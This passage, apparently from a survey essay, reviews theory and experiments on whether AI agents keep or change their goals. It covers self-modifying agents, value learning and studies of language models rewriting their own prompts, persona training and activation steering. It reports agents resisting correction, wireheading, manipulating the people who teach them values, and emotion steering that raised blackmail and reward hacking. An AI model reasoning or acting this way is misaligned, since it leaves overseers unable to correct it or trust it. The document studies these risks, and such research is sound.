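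He proves this by contradiction. Suppose the agent at some point switches to a rival policy because the rival would do strictly better. Then the rival must do better than the original after some observation. But after every observation, the original policy by definition picks the best available combination of action and next policy, and its options include whatever the rival would pick, so the rival can't do better.

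Hibbard defends the third assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Without this assumption, the proof would not show what the agent does when a rewrite and its present policy look equally good. That matters if an agent is bad at predicting what a rewrite would do.

### Three ways to score the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent would rewrite its goals depends heavily on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, such as moving a chess piece. The other picks the agent's utility function for the next step, which may be the one it has now. The agent then receives an observation from the world and acts according to the function it picked.

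A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less. The agent multiplies a score one step away by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, a score two steps away by γ², and so on. Call its present utility function u₁, the function it will have after its first action u₂, and so on, and write h₁, h₂ and h₃ for everything that has happened in the world by the end of steps 1, 2 and 3. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

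- The hedonistic agent scores each step by the new utility function it picks at that step. It maximizes E_same[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …].
- The ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it does to itself. It maximizes E_same[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …].
- The realistic agent also scores every step by its present utility function, and it foresees how a modification would change its behavior. It maximizes E_new[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …].

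E is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In E_same, the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions, while in E_new, any new policy takes over as soon as the agent adopts it.

Suppose someone offered the donor a pill that would make her feel that everything was wonderful. A hedonistic donor would take it. An ignorant donor would see no harm in it, because she would expect to keep giving to the vaccination campaign. A realistic donor would refuse it, because she would foresee that she would stop giving.

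Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for making legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent now earns 0.6 points a step. After typing the command, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.05 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady score of s a step is worth s × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s.

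| | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to "everything scores 1" | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic agent | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | switches |
| Ignorant agent | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | either |
| Realistic agent | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10) = 1.05 | keeps it |

The realistic agent's total of 1.05 includes the full 0.6 for the first step, because its old policy still chooses that move. The true expected value of switching, in chess points, is 1.05 for any agent, though the hedonistic agent calculates 10 and the ignorant agent calculates 6.

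The realistic agent would be willing to adopt a version of itself that played just as well. If its successor would win x points per step, the rewrite is worth 0.6 + 9x. When x is 0.6, that equals 6, the same as not rewriting.

### Three theorems

According to Theorem 14, no policy is better for the hedonistic agent than one that always switches to "everything scores 1". No step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and switching reaches that maximum. The agent would reach the same conclusion if it foresaw how badly it would play afterwards, because its new utility function would also give lost games a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its scores and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down, and they leave open which outcome to expect.

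The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification (Theorem 15). If two plans differ only in one rewrite, the agent predicts that it will act the same way under both, so it predicts the same observations and scores. Its calculation gives it no reason to make or avoid a harmful rewrite, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. Only his rule about strict improvement keeps them from such accidents.

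Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent starts with a policy that is best by its own way of scoring, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is acting optimally now and considers a successor policy that would make a worse move after some observation. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so this lowers the successor's expected score. The agent could avoid the loss by keeping its original policy, so adopting the successor would not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

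Unlike Hibbard's result, Theorem 16 doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between equally good options. It covers only situations the agent can reach. A successor might contain terrible instructions for a situation that will never come up, and the agent would have no reason to reject it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what such agents maximize. The theorem therefore gives no independent evidence that intelligent machines will keep their goals. It does make clear that, to preserve its goals, an agent has to foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by the goals it has now.

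The model also assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function, can make any change at any time, and knows what each change would do. Exaggerating the agent's power does not weaken the result, because an agent with fewer opportunities has fewer ways to go wrong. The assumption about its knowledge is more serious, because a real agent that misjudged a rewrite could lose its goals by mistake, even if it evaluated the future in the realistic way. Language models have no line of code that states their goals, so researchers have to determine by experiment how stable their values are.

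A realistic agent may also cheat without changing its utility function. The chess player could alter the program that runs the chessboard so that it reports wins, which is similar to the robot's trick with the camera. Theorem 16 does not rule this out.

Even when the theorem applies, the result may be unwelcome. Suppose the designers of a help-desk system meant it to solve customers' problems but wrote a utility function that counts answered emails. A realistic system will resist their attempts to correct this because it predicts that it would answer fewer emails afterwards. Everitt and colleagues mention two similar problems. If a designer lets the utility function change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

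### Does the theorem support the prior-judgment claim?

Much as the prior-judgment claim predicts, the realistic agent rewrites its goals only if the rewrite is at least as good as any alternative, judged by its present goals. But an agent that counts chess points needs no moral beliefs, so the theorem, like Gandhi's refusal, supports at most the weaker claim that agents judge changes by their present desires.

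Even that claim is false of the hedonistic agent. Its present utility function assigns 1.05 to switching and 6 to staying the same, and it switches anyway. One could reply that its real goal was always to get high scores from whatever function it had at the time. Miller and colleagues say something similar about wireheading, in which a machine tampers with the internal gauge that measures its progress. They think the machine's designers were wrong about its goal, which was always a high reading on the gauge. This may be the best description of a particular machine, and engineers could look for evidence in its code. But if we redescribe every agent this way, the claim becomes true by definition, as it did when we inferred what the debt collector most wanted from what he did.

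The ignorant agent may rewrite its goals without judging the change to be an improvement. It is a weaker counterexample to the prior-judgment claim, which concerns deliberate changes, because this agent doesn't understand what it is doing to itself.

An agent could also give some weight to its present utility function and some to its future one, much as Pettigrew proposes that people weigh their present and future selves. In the chess example, the switch is worth 1.05 by the present function and 10 by the future one. If the future function has weight w, switching is worth 1.05 × (1 − w) + 10w, which exceeds 6 when w is above about 0.55. Such an agent might be unwise, but Theorem 16 doesn't rule it out, because the theorem applies only to agents that evaluate the future in a different way.

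### Could an agent be willing to learn new values?

Designers who aren't sure what goals to give an agent may want it to learn them from people. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studies how an agent's current values can interfere with this learning, a problem he calls motivated value selection. An agent that learns by asking questions could pick people who are likely to give the answer it prefers, or wait until they are tired. To be told that sacrificing one person for several is acceptable, it could ask about pulling a lever to divert a trolley instead of pushing a man in front of it. In extreme cases it could take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

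In his main example, which is deliberately absurd, an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it should bake people cakes and a 50 percent chance that it should kill them. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right. The agent can first ask its programmers which is right, and it will then care only about the one they name. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1.

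| Answer the agent expects | Values it uses to score its later actions | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either, with equal chances | its present 50–50 values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either, with equal chances | the values it will have by then | 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake" | the values it will have by then | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Cake", so it already values only cake | the values it will have by then | 1 | 1 |

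In the first row, the agent gives half credit to whatever it would do after hearing the answer. One cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths count for 1.5, for an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. The realistic agent evaluates its future this way, which is why it resists learning.

If the agent uses the values it will have after asking, it expects to score 1 for baking one cake or 3 for killing three people. The average is 2, which beats the 1.5 it expects from killing three people without asking, so it asks. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", it expects asking to lead to a score of only 1. It then avoids asking, because it can score 1.5 by staying uncertain and killing three people. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have preferred to hear "cake" and might have schemed to get that answer. Like the hedonistic agent, it favors whichever values will be easiest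 to satisfy.

Armstrong borrows a remedy from probability theory. If you know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that a bridge has collapsed, you should already believe that it has. Similarly, an agent that knows its programmers will say "cake" should value only cake now. It then scores 1 whether or not it asks, as in the last row. More generally, whatever the agent does, its expected future confidence in a value must equal its present confidence. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

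The rule has a loophole. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it should make cakes and a 50 percent chance that it should make something else. It can make three of one or one of the other, but will learn which is easier only just before it acts. It plans to make whichever is easier, so it expects a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If its programmers are going to tell it that the harder option is right, it will expect only 1 after hearing them, so it avoids the conversation. This doesn't break the rule, because the conversation would have left its overall confidence in cakes at 50 percent. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easier to make. He admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, and that the requirement may be too strong.

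He also offers a cruder design that compensates the agent for any change to its goals. Suppose the agent expects a score of 6 if it keeps its present goals and 50 under its new ones. When the change happens, its program subtracts 50 from its score and adds 6. If it expected only 2 under the new goals, the program would subtract 2 and add 6. In both cases the agent expects 6 whether or not its goals change, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the change.

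Before the change, this agent acts as if its present goals would last forever, so it can behave strangely. Suppose it can earn 5 points by acting today or 6 by acting on Friday, and its goals will change on Thursday. It waits for Friday and earns neither. It will also give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong also mentions that the agent may have no motive to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or may build other agents that lack it.

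### Can an agent trust its successor?

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* distinguishes between wanting to keep one's goals and knowing which rewrites will preserve them. A machine might understand that it should protect its goals but not know how to make itself more intelligent without losing them. It could then refuse all such improvements or accept the risk.

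One way to remove the risk is to require a proof before any change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful by its present utility function. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this kind of reasoning about successors. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it tries to prove that any action those axioms prove safe really is safe.

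A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents an agent from proving that a successor with the same axioms is reliable. If a sufficiently powerful set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Axioms that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can give its successor weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove, but the successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

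An agent that accepts strong evidence instead of proof avoids this obstacle, but small risks add up. If every rewrite has a 1 percent chance of corrupting its goals, their chance of surviving a hundred rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A realistic agent might knowingly begin such a series. Suppose an upgrade would raise the chess player's score from 0.6 to 0.7 points a step, with a 1 percent chance of ruining its goals and cutting the score to 0.05. Its average score would be 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.6935, which is higher than 0.6, so it would accept the upgrade.

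### What if others can see the agent's goals?

Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes never depends on how it has modified itself. This assumption fails when people or other machines can see the agent's goals and respond to them, as Tom could see Ines's motives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions such situations as exceptions to goal preservation. Suppose an agent expects 0.6 points a step by its present standard if it keeps its goals, but 0.7 after changing them, because others would treat it better. Changing would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9, compared with 6 for staying the same, so an agent that evaluates the future realistically would change.

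Miller and colleagues think that most cases of this kind meet three conditions. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. In their example, the paperclip machine realizes that its programmers may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and it makes its code easier to read so that they can check.

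Later in the story the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but doing so no longer serves its goals. It even searches itself for any hidden mechanism that its former self might have left to restore the old goal. It has the same reason to preserve its new goals as it had to preserve the old one.

Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If a more intelligent agent can see more advantages in changing its goals, then its goals will depend partly on its intelligence. The researchers don't claim that this happens everywhere, since an agent far more powerful than all others would not need to please the others. But among many evenly matched agents, competition could force each one to give up nearly all of its original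 goals, until they all had almost the same ones.

We can only guess how often an artificial agent would be in this position. Others would have to verify that its code contained the goals it displayed. They would also know that an agent that had rewritten its goals once could do so again if circumstances changed, and Miller and colleagues accept that this ability can reduce trust. Their argument is consistent with the reasoning behind Theorem 16, because the agent judges every change by the goals it has at the time. The argument shows that an agent judging this way can conclude that it should give up a goal.

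### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Arguments for goal preservation appeal to means-rationality, but according to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

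For example, a man saves for a boat until he stops wanting one, and then he has no need to save. While he wanted the boat, he never refused to do what was necessary to get it. Preserving his desire would have made him more likely to end up with a boat, but it doesn't follow that he was irrational to lose it.

The argument is less persuasive if he loses the desire on purpose. Suppose he takes a pill on Monday, knowing it will end his interest in boats by Tuesday. On Monday he still wants the boat, but he is doing something that will prevent him from getting it. A defender of Southan and colleagues could reply that means-rationality requires him only to take the necessary means or give up the goal, and that taking the pill is a way to give it up.

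The realistic agent can't use this excuse because it adds up the scores that its present utility function gives to all future steps, including those after it would have stopped using that function. The pill is just an option with a low score. The timing problem therefore challenges the further claim that every rational agent must evaluate its future this way, but it doesn't refute Theorem 16.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one objector thought that engineers would probably build AI systems that use their present values to score all future states, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If so, the danger remains even if rationality doesn't require agents to score states this way. Another reader suspected that the dispute was only about the word "goal", and worried about any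 machine that cared about something the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder.

However, Gandhi presumably believes that murder is wrong, as well as wanting people not to die. If Southan and colleagues are right, means-rationality alone doesn't require him to keep that desire. But his belief still gives him a reason to keep it, and this is the kind of reason Sawin had in mind.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were set by chance. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires. This supports goal preservation as a tendency, which is a weaker claim than Theorem 16 but doesn't depend on picking a convenient goal such as making paperclips.

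In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If an act promotes a goal by making success more likely, we need to specify which alternative we are comparing it with. Keeping the paperclip goal will probably lead to more paperclips than adopting the goal of making thumbtacks, but it may lead to fewer than adopting the goal of running a popular paperclip company. Everitt and colleagues avoid the question by giving each available option a score.

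*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of the parallel argument about survival, argues that surviving may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The same is true of preserving a goal. Suppose an office system scores 10 points for its reports and 1 for tidy files. If deleting the tidiness goal freed enough memory to raise its report score to 12, its total by its present standard would rise from 11 to 12, even with no points for tidiness. It would do better to delete that goal, which is a case of Omohundro's exception about storage. The theorem doesn't cover this case because, in the model of Everitt and colleagues, storing a utility function uses no resources.

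The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has a more basic objection. In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020) he argues that the usual case for goal preservation depends on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI might well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Hibbard's example of a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise suggests how this could begin. The agent has to match these words to something in the model of the world that it learns. Hibbard accepts that they may match nothing, but they might also match more than one thing. After learning more medicine, the agent may find that one treatment would give Smith a longer life and another a more vigorous one. It can't decide between them by preserving its goal, because it first has to work out what "healthy" covers. If the word allows either answer, the agent's choice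 will determine what it pursues from then on, even if this is called interpreting the goal rather than changing it.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses Totschnig's idea of full autonomy, notes that no widely accepted mechanism explains how a utility-maximizing agent could derive a new final utility function. Totschnig may therefore be describing a machine that nobody knows how to build. But the paper also questions whether intelligence has to involve utility functions. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of the world that a system either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips, and it need not serve any final goal. Once such a system had enough paperclips, its goal would give it little reason to resist a new one.

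## How stable are language models' values when they or others revise them?

The theorems on self-modifying agents concern a machine with an explicit utility function, which a language model lacks. A language model continues a text by predicting what comes next, using billions of numbers called weights. If it usually gives honest answers, no single weight makes it do so. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on a vast amount of writing, from which it learns to imitate many kinds of character, and then, in post-training, teach it to play one in particular, a helpful assistant.

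The theorems describe an agent that chooses how to rewrite itself, so they apply only loosely to language models. These models don't normally edit their own weights, and their values change mostly because developers train them.

Different kinds of approval are also easy to confuse. If the donor thinks about her pill and takes it, she has judged the change right. An employee who tells her boss that the new company values are wonderful may not mean it. If doctors alter a patient's medication while she is asleep, they haven't asked her, even if she likes the result. Language models can be in any of these positions, and their approving text may look the same in each.

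### Six models rewrite their own instructions

A language model can at least rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation, if someone gives it the tools. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave such tools to six models. Each started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tested it by talking with a copy of itself that used the draft, wrote an evaluation, and then adopted or dropped the draft. After each change, it left a note for its next version and started again. A run normally ended after 20 rounds unless the model declared itself finished sooner.

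Each run used one of three instructions. The first gave the model no goal and told it that it could do nothing if it preferred. The second told it to create a happier version of itself, and the third told it to create a better version and decide for itself what "better" meant. Each model did three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Finished with no goal | Finished when told to become happier | Finished when told to become better | Finished in all | Drafts rejected |
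| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

The models declared themselves finished in 31 runs. The two Claude models did so in all 18 of theirs, and GPT-4o in only one of nine. To find out whether 20 rounds was simply too few, Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's runs continue for 101, and it still didn't finish. The instruction mattered less than the model, but it did matter. With no goal, the models finished 15 runs out of 18, and when told to become better they finished 7. (A technical limit cut off Grok-4's three attempts to become better after 18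 or 19 rounds.)

A model that really judges its changes should reject some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. Some of the unadopted drafts may have been rough versions of prompts that the model adopted later. Opus also held about 14 test conversations per round, compared with fewer than 3 for GPT-4o. But a model that rejects drafts doesn't necessarily finish. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44 percent of its drafts and finished only twice.

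The reasons GPT-4o gave for its changes suggest that it approved them without much judgment. In round 50 of its long run, it kept the structure of its prompt, swapped some of the adjectives ("Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic"), and called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. We learn little from a model's praise of one draft when it praises nearly every draft it writes.

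Opus's rejections are better evidence of judgment, because they determined which prompts it ended up with, but it based its judgments on weak tests. When told to become better, the models wrote 631 notes to justify or evaluate changes, or to explain why they were stopping. Stroganov searched all of these notes and found none in which a model considered that a draft might have looked better by chance. No model repeated a test to find out. A model's answer to the same question varies between attempts, so one good conversation is weak evidence for a new prompt.

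### Would the old prompt have chosen the new one?

If the prior-judgment claim holds for these models, a model judging by its old standards should approve of the changes it makes. Stroganov came closest to testing this with a blind audit of the runs in which models tried to become better. He had each model answer questions it had used to test a new prompt, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

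The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available. The table separates each model's first change, when the old prompt was empty, from its later changes.

| Model | First change: new answer better | First change: old answer better | First change: no stable verdict | Later changes: new answer better | Later changes: old answer better | Later changes: no stable verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
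| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All five | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 40 |

Opus did best, with the new prompt winning 7 of 10 comparisons and the old prompt winning 1. But five of those seven wins came from its first change, when the judge was unmodified Opus. Opus and Sonnet stopped making changes early, which left only six comparisons for auditing their later changes, and these split evenly.

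In the 60 comparisons of later changes, the judge chose the old answer 11 times and the new answer 9 times, regardless of their order. In the other 40, its choice changed when the order was reversed. The models had adopted all of these changes, but the judge did not generally favor the new answers under the standard being replaced.

GPT-5.1 did worst, with 8 verdicts for the old prompt and 3 for the new. The judge often preferred the old answers because they were shorter and more concrete. The decline may not be real, since two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven by chance more than a fifth of the time. If it is real, we can't tell from the audit whether GPT-5.1 was trying to meet its old standard and misjudged what its edits would do, or whether its approval was just the kind of text that usually accompanies a new version of something.

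GPT-4o never gave a stable verdict. Its changes may have made no difference to its answers, or it may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. A different judge might have noticed differences that GPT-4o missed.

The audit also compares answers rather than values. Suppose a model replaced "be honest" with "keep people cheerful". Its advice on boiling rice might become friendlier and no less accurate, so the model using the old prompt might choose the new answer. The audit would count this as approval, although anyone who wanted the model to be honest would have opposed the change. To test approval of values, researchers would have to show the old version the proposed change and its effects in cases where honesty and cheerfulness conflict.

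### Did the stated values last?

Stroganov also examined the values that the models wrote into their prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as something to aim for in at least five of every model's nine runs, and all three were present from the first prompt. Helpfulness did so for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four runs. The Claude models treated safety more as a rule to obey than as a good to pursue. None of the models adopted deception, power or harm as a value, even when they had no assigned goal.

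The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty, though this doesn't show that it dropped the value. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helping anyone, but in Sonnet's own tests it worked as well as a 50-word version. If those tests were accurate, Sonnet's behavior came mostly from its weights rather than the prompt.

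The same explanation may account for much of the stability. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values before they had written any prompts. Each model's final prompts were slightly closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. If the donor kept rewriting a note on her refrigerator about what matters in life, the note would probably go on mentioning children, because the same woman would be writing it each time. Similarly, the same weights produced all 101 of GPT-4o's versions. In the theorems, by contrast, a rewrite can change the agent that makes the next rewrite. Stroganov's runs therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if models could edit their weights.

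Stroganov's results also provide little evidence about conduct, since a model can flatter users even when its prompt praises honesty. Apart from the audit, he measured what the prompts said and did not test whether early and late versions behaved differently on any standard benchmark. With only three runs for each combination, one different outcome would change a model's completion rate by 33 percentage points. He also acknowledges that Claude, one of the models in the study, helped to write the paper. Developers have since replaced all six models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

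### Telling a model to become happier

In the runs without an assigned goal, no model made its own happiness a goal, so that aim came from the instruction, and the models were not asked whether they wanted it.

The models interpreted it in very different ways. GPT-5.1 wrote itself permissions, such as permission to be glad that it exists and to stop without second-guessing, until one prompt reached 2,813 words. GPT-4o gradually stopped describing itself as an AI. In an early prompt, it wrote that it didn't experience emotions in the human sense, but by round 19 it was writing about finding deep joy in "the boundless dance of existence". Grok-4 settled on contentment and finished all three of its runs.

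In a typical run, 99 percent of the prompts mentioned the user when the models were trying to become better, but only 31 percent did when they were trying to become happier. A single instruction changed what the models wrote about their purpose, though no one measured whether they became less helpful.

Gemini-3 Pro invented a series of characters and had each one find fault with the one before. The Weaver enjoyed joining threads, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and was replaced by the Gardener, who found tending things a burden. A few rounds later, Gemini went back to being the Weaver, and then the Gardener. Each change was supposed to be an improvement, but real improvements by one standard couldn't lead back to the starting point. Either Gemini's standard kept changing, or its criticisms had little to do with any standard.

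None of this text is evidence that the models felt anything. GPT-5.1 wrote instructions to itself to be glad, but it also wrote that it was not a sentient being. In one of Opus's tests, the copy using the new prompt criticized the prompt for mentioning "sycophancy" too often. When Opus pointed out that the word wasn't there, the copy admitted it had made up the criticism. If a model can be confidently wrong about the words in front of it, its reports about its inner states deserve at least as much caution.

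### How developers train a character

Developers can give a model a new character through training as well as through a prompt. Companies had already done this without disclosing the full details when Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method in *Open Character Training*. They applied it to three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and to eleven characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that disguises harmful advice as help.

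For each character, the researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person, which they called a constitution. The training then had two stages:

1. A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without seeing the constitution. The researchers then adjusted the small model's weights to make answers of the first kind more likely and answers of the second kind less likely.
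2. The partly trained model produced 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, all in character. The researchers trained it further on this material.

To avoid relying on the models' descriptions of themselves, the researchers gave each model pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt whichever it would most like to have without naming it. Another model read the response and identified the trait. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits by how strongly each model favored them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so models that had started out quite different now favored much the same traits.

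The new characters were also hard to remove. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier was then used to identify the trained character from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. After only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing, trained characters persisted better on average than those created only by a system prompt. However, all three models were small, and the researchers relied on other models as judges.

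Nobody asked the original models whether they approved of their new characters. Asking the trained models wouldn't help much, because they tend to favor whatever their training favored. When models trained as saboteurs could choose their preferred traits, they chose to be more argumentative and less remorseful. The drug company's volunteers present the same problem, since their enthusiasm for the pill may be one of its effects. The second stage makes the problem worse for the models because it trains each one on thousands of its own statements about who it is and what it values.

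### Steering a model, and letting it drift

Researchers can also change a model's character while it is running. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains how researchers use activations to find a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a trait. They average the activations from responses that show the trait, then subtract the average from responses that don't. With lists of only two numbers, if flattering answers averaged (5, 2) and plain ones (3, 2), the vector for flattery would be (2, 0).

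Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Researchers call this steering. Steering does not change the weights, so the effect ends when the researchers stop. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, steering sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent answers, and it was less reliable on average than training. Researchers can also use the vector just to monitor whether a trait is getting stronger.

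Lu and colleagues used the same idea to study the assistant character. They had three larger open models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the activations with those behind the models' ordinary answers. They call the direction of the difference the Assistant Axis. Shifting a model's activations slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt other roles fully. Larger shifts often made its writing mystical and theatrical.

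Models can move along this axis without anyone deliberately steering them. They stayed close to the assistant character during programming and other well-defined tasks, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis prevented this without reducing the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its intended character.

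This kind of change is harder to classify than training. It isn't self-modification, because the model doesn't intend it, and the developers don't intend it either. It resembles what happens when someone makes new friends and gradually picks up their opinions. Maiya's trained characters might be more resistant, but the continued conversation used to test them was much shorter and calmer than the conversations that caused drift.

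Drift may also help explain the happiness runs, which called for this kind of self-reflection. Gemini's Weaver and GPT-4o's dance of existence resemble the mystical characters that Lu and colleagues produced by steering. The two studies used different models, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the happiness prompts came from models slipping into another role and are weak evidence of what is good for those models.

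### Representations of emotion

If a language model had something like emotional dispositions, developers might be able to adjust them directly. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotions. Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and increased the rate of bad behavior such as blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure).

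Van der Ben and colleagues looked for similar directions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had the models write nine stories about each emotion without naming it, averaged the activations from those stories, and removed whatever the averages shared with neutral stories. In both models, the main difference between emotions correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with peaks of 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. The match with ratings of emotional intensity or excitement was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

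Models of different kinds seem to organize emotions somewhat as people do. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether the directions they found affect how their two models behave. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) studies outward behavior and reports that emotional material in the context can change some of a model's decisions over a series of steps, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model.

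*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues against treating such findings as evidence of feeling. A model that learns to predict human writing may pick up the connections it contains between fear, anger, joy and shame without having any emotions. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a model needs its representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next. A novelist can likewise use her understanding of fear to write about a frightened child without being afraid. Better evidence would be a state that tracked what had happened to the system itself and that human emotion concepts from its training couldn't fully explain.

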